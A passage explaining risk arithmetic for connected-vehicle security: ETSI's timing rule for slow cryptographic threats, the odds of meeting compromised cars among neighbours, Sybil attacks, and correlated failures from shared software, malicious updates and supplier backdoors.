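ETSI makes an exception to this arithmetic for slow threats to cryptography, such as quantum computers. The risk is critical if

X + Y + T > Z

X is how long the protection must last, Y is how long it takes to replace, T is how long people need to develop trust in the replacement, and Z is how long it will be before someone can break the current protection. Suppose a status message needs protection for only a few seconds, replacing the fleet's signatures takes ten years, and people need another three years to trust the new ones. The risk is critical today if someone could break the current signatures within 13 years, even though no one can do so now.

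### How many insiders are within range

A risk rating does not show how often a driver will be near an insider. If each neighbouring car is compromised with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n neighbours is an insider is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Share of cars compromised | At least one among 20 neighbours | At least one among 1,000 cars in a day |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.02% | 1% |
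| 0.1% | 2% | 63% |
| 1% | 18% | over 99.9% |

Only cars with radios count as neighbours, so exposure is lower where few cars have them. Most insiders would probably leave most passing cars alone, so a car can be near an insider without being attacked.

Even if 1% of cars are compromised, the formula puts the chance that insiders are a majority of 20 neighbours (11 or more) far below one in a trillion. But a single insider with 20 valid certificates can pose as 20 cars and outnumber the other 19. Without a defence against Sybil attacks, the chance of a dishonest majority is therefore 18%, the chance that at least one of the 20 neighbours is an insider.

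The assumption of independence also fails when many cars share the same software. Suppose one manufacturer makes nine in ten equipped cars, as Volkswagen seems to in Europe. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance that an attacker has taken over all of them, and that no other cars are compromised. A randomly chosen equipped car then has a 0.9% chance of being compromised. The formula gives a 17% chance of at least one insider among 20 neighbours, but the real chance is about 1%, because either all the manufacturer's cars are compromised or none are.

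Both calculations give an average of 0.18 insiders among the 20 neighbours. If vehicles are compromised independently, a driver often meets one insider and almost never meets many. If the vehicles share a flaw, the driver usually meets none, but when attackers exploit the flaw, about 18 of the 20 neighbours are compromised. Defences that rely on comparing neighbours would then fail across Europe at the same time.

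Several of the NIS Cooperation Group's top risks have this pattern, including a malicious over-the-air update, a hostile state's pressure on a parts supplier, and a backdoor in an open-source library used across the industry. The backdoor could affect several manufacturers at once, so buying from different makers would not ensure that the cars fail independently. The group does recommend using several suppliers, which helps against a flaw in any one supplier's own products.

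European rules for approving new vehicles require secure updates, but the manufacturer itself verifies what an update contains, so the group considers the rules inadequate against deliberately malicious updates. It found no recorded direct attack on a car's driving software but cites evidence that manufacturers can control vehicles remotely. In 2022 a tractor maker disabled stolen machines during the war in Ukraine, and in 2025 a European bus operator found an undisclosed function that let the manufacturer stop the buses.

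Independence also fails when the attacker chooses a location, for example by parking beside a busy road. The attacker can also pick a corner where a building blocks the view and a time when few other equipped cars are nearby, so the place most exposed to the attack may also have the fewest honest witnesses. An attacker who wants to harm a particular person can follow that person's car, and the victim's exposure then does not depend on the share of dishonest cars in the fleet.
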